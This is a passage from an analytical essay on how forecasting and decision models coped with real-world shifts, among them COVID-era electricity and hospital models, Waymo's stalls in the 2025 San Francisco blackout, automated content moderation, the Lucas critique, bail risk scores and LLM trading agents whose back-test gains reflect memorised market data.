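Electricity demand forecasts can be checked quickly and exactly, so their errors are easier to study than those of hospital models. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude studied the kind of model used by EDF, France's main electricity supplier, where they worked. They trained it on national demand from 2012 to August 2019. For each half hour of the day, the model adds up separate effects of the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. The table gives average errors as a percentage of actual demand.

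| Model | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Adaptive | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Adaptive, with a break at lockdown | 1.26 | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted mixture of models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The frozen model's error more than tripled, mainly because it predicted too much demand, and EDF's experts had to correct the forecasts. This was mostly concept shift, because ordinary dates and temperatures no longer implied the same demand once offices and shops had closed and every day resembled a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues let the model adjust to the new data, it mainly changed how much weight it gave to earlier demand. The weight on the previous day's demand fell sharply for Mondays, when people no longer went back to work, and rose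 for Saturdays.

The adaptive model multiplies each learned effect by a factor that it updates after every observation. These factors normally change slowly. For the version with a break, the researchers made all the factors very uncertain on the first day of lockdown so that new data could change them quickly. This lowered the error in the first month from 3.66 to 2.73 percent, but someone had to recognize that conditions had changed and enter the date.

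The version with a break can also serve as a rough reference model. The gap between it and the frozen model grew from 0.13 to 2.10 points in the first month, so about 1.97 points of the frozen model's 3.44-point rise came from failure to generalize. The other 1.47 points look like added difficulty, but some of that is only because the reference model was still learning. By the second period, failure to generalize accounted for 1.37 of the remaining 1.73 points. None of the hospital studies of the first wave allows a similar calculation.

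Italy's lockdown had begun a week earlier, so French forecasters could have anticipated some of the change. Obst and colleagues measured how a similar Italian model had to change and applied the same adjustments to the French one. Over the first two days of lockdown, this reduced the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. From mid-April, however, the adjusted model's average error was 6.09 percent, about twice the frozen model's, because Italian demand recovered sooner.

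The Saturday model was also poor on its own, but adding it to the mixture reduced the first month's error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent. It predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much, so their errors partly canceled out. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

### Whether retraining helped

Updating models clearly helped in France, and it usually helped in hospitals too. The longest follow-up is by Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model on emergency visits to a Western Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The model estimates each patient's probability of admission, and adding these up predicts how many beds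 the hospital will need.

Without retraining, the AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than in the training years. But the bed forecast was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, or roughly 12 percent of daily admissions, compared with almost nothing in the training years. Retraining every six months reduced the forecast error to 4.0 beds a day and raised the AUROC to 0.893. Retraining every three months was no better. Even the retrained models' bed forecasts got worse over the years, perhaps because each retraining used all the old data, which left recent changes with little influence. The worst quarter was early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave, nearly two years after Munich's.

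In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that updating the model whenever they detected a shift worked better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic, and better than updating on a fixed schedule.

The Munich study is the exception. Andonov and colleagues warn against retraining too soon, because models retrained on data that included first-wave patients did worse than the originals in the following months. From June to September 2020, the retrained trees had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.931 for the original trees, and the retrained neural network had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.907 for the original network.

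This is weak evidence that a model can overreact to a temporary change, though the idea is plausible. First-wave patients made up only 2 percent of the new training data. The retrained models also did worse on held-out patients from their own training period, with 0.923 for the trees and 0.877 for the network, so they may simply have been worse models. The test also seems to have been very small. Although 61 patients died in those months, the confidence interval for the proportion of deaths that the retrained trees identified, 0.192 to 0.749, matches 6 deaths identified out of 13.

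Kagerbauer and colleagues tried to make their models more robust without using pandemic data. They trained some only on the last seven months of 2019, put the numerical inputs of others on a common scale, and tried to reduce the influence of older data. None of this prevented the drop. The last attempt wasn't a fair test of reducing the influence of older data because, by their description, they multiplied the patients' recorded values by a number that rose from almost 0 to 1 over the training period. A 60-year-old from the middle of the period would have entered the model as a 30-year-old.

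### Size and kind of shift

How well these models performed seems to have depended more on the kind of shift than on its size. Even a change as big as a new disease didn't always affect performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model used to guide decisions about blood cultures, which test for microbes in the blood. From October 2021 to September 2022, its AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with earlier tests, and its calibration was steady, even though 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and none in the training data did. In the veterans' data, the distributions of 19 inputs changed markedly, but ranking hardly changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which studied chest X-rays from when COVID-19 emerged, also found that a model's performance is a poor guide to whether its inputs have changed.

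By contrast, the models in Pennsylvania and France did much worse, even though the patients and the weather were ordinary, because something each model relied on was no longer related to the outcome in the same way.

Changes in patient mix or outcome frequency affected alert counts, precision and calibration more than ranking. The Michigan infection model also followed this pattern. This makes sense, because if everyone's risk doubles, the order of patients stays the same. Forecasts of demand for beds or electricity have to be accurate about the total, so the same kind of change harms them more. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* similarly reports that models trained before the pandemic predicted the number of visits considerably less well afterward.

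This pattern is tentative because it comes from about ten models, and what had changed in each case was judged afterward. The studies also measured the size of the shift in different ways, or not at all. Munich may be a counterexample, because mainly the mix of patients changed there and ranking still seems to have worsened somewhat. The sample is probably also biased toward failures. Wong and colleagues counted sepsis alerts after nurses had complained about them, and researchers had less reason to study models that caused no trouble in 2020.

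## Outages of infrastructure and human support

The pandemic mostly changed the cases models had to handle. An outage can instead remove something a model depends on, such as power, a network connection or the people who check its decisions. Normally, a system's record reflects both the model and this support, so an outage can show how much of the good performance was due to the support. It can also make a model look worse than it is, because the system can fail even when the model works as well as before.

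### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets that day. Fortune reports that people posted videos of them stopped at unlit intersections, sometimes in the middle.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But in some cases a car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, and it waits until someone answers.

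| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 PM | The first signals fail, and for some hours the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 3 PM | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or return them to depots |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals, which matches. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this must be the number of stops,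 since there were only 829 cars.

A stopped car can do harm even if it eventually drives on. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

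### Why the stops don't give a failure rate

Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published soon after the blackout, that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The share of dark signals at which the cars failed is not the figure of about 23 percent that comes from dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 crossings.

Many of the stops may have been unrelated to a dark signal. Waymo says in its filing that the total may include cars held up by heavy traffic, erratic drivers or a congested merge, and that only a manual review of each stop could confirm that the help was needed in every case. But the total also leaves out waits of less than two minutes.

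The 7,000 counts successful crossings, not attempts. A car that waited ten minutes at a signal and then crossed could be counted in both the 7,000 crossings and the 1,593 long stops. If every stop had been at a different dark signal, and all but 63 had ended in one of the 7,000 crossings, the share of long waits would be 1,593 / 7,063, or 22.6 percent. Since some of the stops happened elsewhere, this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

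Even an accurate rate for the whole day would combine five fairly calm hours with the trouble that followed. It would be more useful to know, for each hour, how many dark signals the cars reached, how often they requested help, and how long they waited for it. The number of two-minute stops on an ordinary Saturday would also be useful, but Waymo treats the stoppage data in its quarterly reports as confidential.

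Comparing cars in the blackout with cars in the two thirds of the city that still had power holds the type of car, the software and the day constant. But if the same remote assistants served the whole city, cars outside the blackout would also have waited longer for help. This interference would make the comparison understate the effect of the blackout.

### How working cars can fail together

Suppose that 800 cars are driving in a blackout, each reaches 6 dark signals an hour, and each requests help at 5 percent of them. These numbers are invented. The cars then send

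800 × 6 × 0.05 = 240 requests an hour

If the staff can answer only 200 requests an hour, a backlog of about 35 cars builds up in an hour, and a new request then takes about 10 minutes to get an answer.

The backlog doesn't grow forever in this example, because a waiting car reaches no new signals and so sends no new requests. If W cars are waiting, the other 800 − W send 0.3 requests each per hour, and the backlog stops growing when

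0.3 × (800 − W) = 200

This gives W ≈ 133, so about 133 cars are stopped in the street at any moment, and each request takes 133 / 200 of an hour, or 40 minutes. Every car still crosses 95 percent of dark signals without help and waits for confirmation at the rest, as its designers intended.

When staff are near capacity, a small change in how often cars request help can greatly change the wait. If the cars requested help at 4 percent of signals, they would send 192 requests an hour, and the staff could just about keep up. At 6 percent, the backlog would level off at 244 cars, with waits of 73 minutes. A test of a single car would hardly distinguish these three cases.

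The example also shows why success in small blackouts offers little reassurance about large ones. Waymo says in its blog post that its confirmation procedure had worked during smaller outages. If a blackout affected only 100 of these cars, they would send 30 requests an hour, which the staff could easily answer.

Real queues can be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the robotaxis in the pictures were blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He also suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when requests exceed capacity, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026, so outsiders can't put real numbers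 into the calculation.

### The driving or the rule

The blackout is evidence of how well the cars' learned driving generalized only if that driving caused the stops. The learned part of the system has to recognize a dark signal, predict what other drivers will do, and choose when to go. The rule to wait for confirmation was an engineering decision, which Waymo says it made out of caution soon after it started operating.

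Waymo's account, the only source for these claims, suggests that the cars mostly drove well. They had little trouble for the first few hours and crossed thousands of dark traffic signals. According to Waymo, the problem was a spike in requests that staff couldn't answer quickly enough.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a diagnosis similar to Waymo's. He told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He is more critical of the company than Waymo is, and thinks it should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the agency's current rulemaking, although a company representative conceded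 at the March hearing that Waymo had not performed well that night.

Before Waymo published its explanation, an observer who saw only the stopped cars couldn't have told which of several possible causes was responsible. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that experts suspected a loss of cellular service had cut the cars off from remote staff. Smith also raised this possibility, and suggested another: that staff might have been able to reach the cars but had no recommendation the cars would accept.

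The driving software may still have been partly at fault. The requests surged about five hours after the first signals went dark, and Waymo doesn't explain the delay. More signals may have failed, or traffic may have become heavier. But the sun also set just before 5 PM that day, and unlit streets may have lowered the perception system's confidence. If so, the number of requests per dark signal would have risen at dusk, and the learned perception would be partly responsible. If that number stayed the same, the problem was a lack of capacity to handle the requests. Waymo could presumably check this in its records.

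Whether the driving failed also depends on what counts as driving. The industry standard J3016 classes a car as level 4 if it can bring itself to a safe state without a human, and as level 3 if it relies on a person to take over when asked. Smith says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. By that standard, waiting in the road is poor driving, regardless of who wrote the rule that made the car wait.

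*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) makes a related criticism of the whole industry. Companies design their cars to slow down or stop when uncertain, which lowers the risk of a collision but assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. The blackout was unusual in scale, but the survey lists earlier failures of the same kind. For example, about ten robotaxis stopped together in a San Francisco neighborhood in 2023, and several partly blocked traffic during severe weather in Austin in 2024.

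The stops are also poor evidence about the cars' goals. The designers had programmed the cars to wait, so a car would have waited whether its goal was to get people to their destinations safely, as intended, or to avoid collisions at any cost. More staff or a different rule might have fixed the problem, but more training data probably would not have.

### Whether the fixes carried over

Waymo made two changes for blackouts. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as having a blackout. A Waymo director said that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

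In the queue example, cutting requests from 5 to 1 percent of signals would leave only 48 an hour, so the second change should make a similar backlog much less likely. Whether that change is safe depends on how often the remote assistants used to tell a car not to go. Both changes apply only to dark signals, so they might not help in a different kind of emergency.

The next big test was on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge, and that some sat idle so long that they had to be towed. There was no citywide blackout, so there was no outage to mark on a map and nothing to trigger the alert for dark signals. Many people also lost cell service. Koopman noted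 that a car without communications can't get help, and estimated that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. The shortage of assistants had also been a problem in December, under different conditions.

How much the cars contributed to the gridlock is uncertain. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that they had blocked key streets. His letter also mentioned reports that a manual override for emergency workers hadn't worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). But the bridge was closed, and *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) adds that more people came than expected, many in their own cars. Uber also blamed Waymo, but the two companies compete for riders. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including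 World Cup games and the Super Bowl, which is a fair point because events where nothing goes wrong rarely make the news.

On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of the city. One Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a passenger who spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times, and who could no longer reach customer support.

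Earlier in the year, Waymo cars in San Antonio had made the opposite mistake and driven into deeply flooded streets, which led to a recall (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The cars may have become more cautious around water, replacing one kind of error with another. The reports don't establish this, because the two cities had different floods and no one has published how many cars got through each.

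A fix may fail even on the problem it was meant to solve. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May after trouble in construction zones, then updated its software to handle construction and emergency closures better. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported in late July that the cars would be back within days. In November, California barred them from freeways after three had entered an active construction zone and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars forming a blockade. The update may still have made such mistakes less common, but showing that would require a rate per mile.

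The company's decisions about when to stop service seem to have improved more clearly. In December, it suspended rides nearly an hour after the surge in requests. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the November flood, and it paused service at around 11 AM. That was about 40 minutes after the manhole incident. When more storms were forecast the following week, Waymo paused service before they arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Koopman's diagnosis implies this kind of early pause. But because the cars were off the road, the later storms provided no evidence about how they drive in floods.

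### Content moderation without reviewers

Waymo's cars waited when human help ran short, but in March 2020 YouTube responded to a similar shortage by letting its software remove videos without human review. The software normally finds videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, YouTube could either remove only what the remaining staff had time to check or remove many videos that no one had checked. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that YouTube chose the second option, knowing that it would take down some harmless videos.

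The table combines YouTube's success rates for appeals with other figures from its transparency reports. The number of removals comes from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, the number of appeals from MyJoyOnline, and the number of videos reinstated in the second quarter from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The other figures follow from these.

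| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstatements per 100 removals | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Appeals doubled mostly because removals nearly doubled. The share of appeals that succeeded is more informative. It probably rose because staff now often saw a video for the first time on appeal, so they found mistakes they would previously have caught before removing it.

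Like Waymo's stops, these figures don't give the software's error rate. If people had appealed every wrongful removal, about 1.4 percent of removals would have been wrong. If unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones, the figure would be 50 percent. The true rate is presumably somewhere in this wide range. People also had less reason to appeal than before, because YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos removed without human review. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that the company changed how it counted appeals in June 2020, which may affect the comparison.

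A bigger problem with treating this as a test of generalization is that YouTube changed the system during the episode. It deliberately set the software to catch more videos, and in areas such as violent extremism and child safety it accepted lower accuracy, which more than tripled removals. Many of the mistakes may have been ones the software had always made and reviewers had always corrected. The episode is therefore better evidence of how much the reviewers had contributed than of how the software coped with new kinds of videos.

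Facebook's results went in different directions for different kinds of content. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), the company says that it relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, and that it acted on fewer of them because it had fewer reviewers. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* reports a drop from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second. But the number had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the drop came before the second quarter, and reviewers were absent for only the last few weeks of the first. An interrupted time series would have to account for that earlier decline. Facebook, since renamed Meta, also later revised some of its 2020 figures, including those for suicide and self-injury, according to its *Corrections and adjustments*.

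Automation seemed to do better on hate speech. According to VentureBeat, Facebook removed 22.5 million pieces of it in the second quarter, and its software found 95 percent of them before users reported them, up from 88.8 percent in the first quarter. However, Facebook had improved its detection systems in several languages during those months, so the increase doesn't show how the old software would have performed. The percentage also covers only content that Facebook removed, so it leaves out hate speech that the software missed and no one reported.

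Losing the reviewers also made it harder to measure the effect of losing them. Appeals fell sharply because Facebook could offer them to few people, so the drop doesn't show whether it was making fewer mistakes. The Next Web (2020) reports that the company also couldn't calculate how common violent and graphic content was that quarter. The hospital and electricity studies could compare predictions with deaths or demand, which were recorded anyway. In content moderation, the correct answer is usually whatever a careful human reviewer would decide, so losing reviewers removes much of the data needed to score the software.

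### Outages of AI services

When an AI service such as ChatGPT goes down, the model produces no answers to score, but researchers could still study its users. They could compare how much programmers or students get done before, during and after the outage, ideally alongside similar people who use a different service. A drop in the users' output would show that they had come to rely on the model, but they might rely just as heavily on a model that generalizes badly. An outage would test a model only if the provider switched users to a backup, and it would then test the backup.

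## Policy changes and market breaks

A new rule can change only people's incentives, whereas pandemics and outages mostly change what happens to them. A rule change therefore tests whether a model has learned why people act as they do or just a pattern that held under the old rule. For example, a lender's model may have learned that people with several small loans repay reliably. If a new tax break leads everyone to split one large loan into several, having several small loans will no longer predict repayment, even though the borrowers are the same people.

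### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in the 1970s, when many of them used large statistical models to advise on policy. The models forecast the near future well. They also implied that a country could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the good forecasts were no evidence for this advice. The models had the form

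yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y describes the economy, x is policy, ε is noise, and θ stands for the numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare policies, an adviser changed x and kept θ the same. But θ reflects the decisions of people and firms, who decide partly by what they expect policy to be. A new policy changes their expectations, and so it changes θ.

In Lucas's main example, producers make more when the price of their own good rises relative to other prices. They see their own price at once but have to guess the general price level. If all prices rise faster than expected, each producer mistakes part of the rise for a gain of its own, and output goes up:

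output above normal = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and producers expect 2 percent inflation. In years when inflation is 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal. A model fitted to such years would predict that permanent inflation of 4 percent keeps output 1 percent higher. Once producers expect 4 percent, however, output returns to normal. The value of b can change too, because

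b = β · τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where β is how strongly producers respond, τ² is how much relative prices vary, and σ² is how unpredictable the general price level is. If a new policy raises σ² from the same size as τ² to three times that size, b falls by half, since producers now attribute most price rises to inflation. Testing the model on randomly chosen old years wouldn't reveal any of this, because people in those years had the old expectations.

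Lucas thought that θ usually, but not always, changes slowly. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people hardly cut their spending, so the share of after-tax income that they spend jumps immediately.

The remedy is to look for relationships that a new policy does not change. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, define "structure" as invariance to changes in the environment. To predict how a raise affects working hours, an economist may only need to know how hours responded to past raises. Predicting the effect of the first income tax with several brackets may require knowing how people value free time against money. The BART forecasters used their weights on time and cost in a similar way. But estimating structure requires assumptions about what people want and how well they pursue it, so Galiani and Pantano recommend keeping some outside variation to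 test the model instead of using it all for fitting.

Some rule changes are unfair tests of a model. Lucas argues that people's responses are predictable only if they understand the new rule. If officials make a series of unexplained decisions, people work out the pattern gradually, and even a model with the right structure may fail for a while.

### Bail reform and "zombie predictions"

When American police arrest someone, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home until trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, based on records of past defendants, that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson (2018) warn that such scores can be "zombie predictions", which reflect risks that newer policies have reduced.

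Defendants often miss court because they forget the date or can't leave work. In a New York City experiment, simple text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21 percent and more informative ones by 26 percent. If a score trained on people who got no reminders gives someone a 40 percent risk of missing court, and a text lowers that risk by 26 percent, the true risk is about 30 percent. In Jefferson County, Colorado, 92 percent of defendants reached by phone came to court, compared with 73 percent of the others. This is weaker evidence, because people who answer the phone may be more likely to come anyway.

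Koepke and Robinson compare the projections of a Colorado risk tool with what happened when courts used it. The percentages are for released defendants.

| Risk group | Missed dates: projected | Denver 2013 | Mesa County 2014 | New offenses: projected | Denver 2013 | Mesa County 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 20 | 8 | 21 |
| 3 | 23 | 16 | 13 | 31 | 15 | 25 |
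| 4 (highest) | 49 | 20 | 15 | 42 | 18 | 28 |

The tool still ranked the groups correctly, but the highest group missed far fewer dates than projected. Reminders probably don't explain the whole difference. A 26 percent reduction would lower the top figure from 49 to about 36, not to 20 or 15. It would also lower the risk in the first group, but that risk rose. Fitting a tool too closely to its original data produces a similar pattern, with the low groups above their projections and the high groups below. Denver also put 23 percent of its defendants in the top group, compared with a projected 8 percent, so that group may have included milder cases.

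New offenses provide a rough check, since a reminder about a court date should hardly affect them. In Denver, they were less than half the projected rate in every group, which suggests that Denver differed from the original sample in some other way. In Mesa County, new offenses in the two lower groups were close to the projections. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool built with data from several states, fits the argument best. In its highest groups, the rate of missed court dates was 30 percent instead of the projected 40, while the rate of new criminal activity was 52 percent instead of 55.

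None of these figures compares the same court before and after a reform with a known date. Koepke and Robinson cite a before-and-after comparison of Kentucky by Megan Stevenson, but it measured outcomes, not the accuracy of a risk score. After Kentucky introduced a new risk tool and other changes, releases rose only trivially and both missed court dates and pretrial crime increased, so we can't assume that every reform lowers risk.

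New York City could have provided a better test. Its Criminal Justice Agency planned a new tool based on data from 2009 to 2015, and the city expanded supervised release in March 2016. Researchers could freeze the tool and compare predicted with actual missed court dates before and after the expansion. If the gap between them suddenly widened, that would show that the tool's predictions had depended on the level of support defendants received before the expansion. It wouldn't necessarily show that the designers could have done better, because hardly anyone in the training data had received the new support.

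### Credit models in conflicts

Varshavskiy, Boboeva and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers*, studied models that predict whether borrowers will default. They split four sets of loans at the date of a conflict and two others at random. For each column of data, they measured the distance between the distributions in the two parts, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and averaged the distances over the columns.

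| Loans | Event | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | Trade conflict, March 22, 2018 | 0.2250 |
| Azerbaijan | Armed conflict, December 30, 2021 | 0.1802 |
| Kazakhstan | Armed conflict, December 30, 2021 | 0.1212 |
| Lending Club (public data) | Trade conflict, March 22, 2018 | 0.1193 |
| Uzbekistan | None | 0.0050 |
| Jordan | None | 0.0026 |

The shift for Tajikistan is 45 times that for Uzbekistan, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of a conflict. A random split produces two similar halves whatever happened in the country, whereas a split by date also captures years of ordinary change. Six of the 20 columns in the Tajik data are economy-wide measures such as exchange rates and the price of oil. If those six had shifted by 0.7 and the other 14 by only 0.02, the average would be 0.224, almost exactly the reported figure. The Kazakh data have no such columns and still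 shifted by 0.12, so something else changed there. Splitting every dataset at a quiet date as well would have shown how much shift to expect without a conflict.

The study doesn't establish how much accuracy the models lost. For the five private datasets, it reports a composite score instead of the AUROC before and after each event.

As a remedy, Varshavskiy and colleagues, most of whom work for zypl.ai, propose retraining the models on an equal mix of real loans and artificial ones, some of which have extreme values. They generated the artificial loans with their own software. They report that adding extreme cases improved results in 135 of 256 trials, or 53 percent. Their tables show an improvement, meaning a score above zero, in only 101 of the 224 trials that used extreme cases, or 45 percent.

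The score itself is also hard to trust. If Δ is the change in the retrained model's AUROC after the event, the formula implies that

score ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−100Δ))

A score above 0.5 is possible only if the retrained model did better after the event than before. The formula also penalizes any change in AUROC, so the highest possible score for Azerbaijan is about 0.95, but the paper reports 0.998. Either the formula or the calculation must be wrong. Uzbekistan, which had no shock, has a top score of 0.745, which suggests that a model can score high without having to withstand a shock.

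### Trading agents and remembered markets

A language-model trading agent uses a language model to decide what to buy and sell, based on prices and news. Researchers can test one on a market break by replaying an old crash as a back-test, but the model may have read about that crash in training. *Profit Mirage* (2025) is named after the illusory profits that such leaks can produce.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Luna's memory of the market by having it guess, without any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.55.

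Careless dating can also leak future information into back-tests. One simple rule bought stocks after good headlines and sold them short after bad ones. It appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date. But many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, and when the rule could trade only from the next opening, it lost 0.067 percent.

Wang then ran agents based on six models through the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026, hiding each headline until its time of publication. To separate skill from luck with the market, Wang used the equation

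return = α + β₁·market + β₂·size + β₃·growth + β₄·momentum + noise

The β terms are the return the agent would have earned just by holding certain broad types of stock, and α is the rest of its return. None of the 91 runs had a significant α.

A companion study, Wang (2026), *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents before 598 earnings announcements. An agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash gained an average of 0.326 percent per announcement before the model's January 2025 cutoff and lost 0.255 percent after it. The market also changed between the two periods, so this drop is not clear evidence that the agent relied on memory. Buying before every announcement would have gained about 0.38 percent in the earlier period, which covered 2020 and 2022, and lost 0.326 percent in the later one, which covered 2026. That simple rule does not depend on memory, and its returns fell by more than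 the agent's.

Hiding the company's name is a better check because it keeps the market the same. Wang found that the agent made its early gain only when it could see the names. When GPT-5.6 Luna received only the stock symbol and dates, it guessed the direction correctly for 59.2 percent of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3 percent after. That 5.9-point difference could easily be chance, since at most 169 announcements came after the cutoff.

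Some language-model methods seem to help on new data. *LLM as a Risk Manager* (2026) used a model to screen trades in prediction markets, where people bet on events. The trades relied on statistical links between the prices of different bets, and the model gave lower priority to links that looked fragile. On data from after the model's training cutoff, the screening raised total profit from $3,800 to $7,200. The share of winning trades hardly changed, but the average loss fell from $700 to $418.

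### Live trading and the April 2025 tariffs

Running agents on live markets prevents leaks, but the same days can't be rerun live. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents based on 21 models for 50 trading days, and *LiveMACE* (2026) ran five models for about 30 days with simulated money. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in random choices ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. One live run is therefore a poor way to rank models. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also found that the design of the agent around the model mattered more than the model, so a live test may not mainly measure the model.

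The American tariff announcements of April 2025 would have been a good event for such a test, because they had a clear date and trading agents didn't cause them. But *LiveTradeBench* started in August 2025 and *LiveMACE* in April 2026, and Wang's replays skip 2025. *LiveOption* (2026) tests eight models on market data from 2025. One has a cutoff in January 2026, another has one during 2025, and four have no published cutoff, so the paper doesn't rule out that training data from the test period affected the results. Researchers could still replay April 2025 with some of the models Wang used. The training data of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 3B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, should not include the announcements.

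Anyone running such a replay would have to examine the agents' decisions as well as their losses, because an agent can lose less in a crash simply by holding more cash. When Wang told an agent to keep 30 percent in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. This shows that the agent followed the instruction, but it isn't evidence that the agent could predict a fall.

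Wang's companion study also examined 409 cases in which a stock fell by at least 3 percent after bad news. The Gemini-based agent assessed 385 of these falls and judged 368 of them too large, and it bought after 96 percent of all the falls. Buying after every fall beat the average stock by 1.85 percentage points over 20 days in 2020, when the market rebounded, but by only 0.33 points in 2022. An agent that buys nearly every time can therefore appear more skilled in one crash than in another even if it behaves the same way in both.

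### Policies that respond to the outcome

Officials often change a rule because of the very outcome a model predicts. Lucas represents policy as

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

where λ describes the rule that officials follow and η covers accidents and other influences. If a county introduces reminders after a year with unusually many missed court dates, the change comes from y, the state of affairs itself. As with the hospital that changed its admission rules after a terrible month, the numbers would probably have improved anyway, so the reminders would seem to have made the old risk score more obsolete than they really had.

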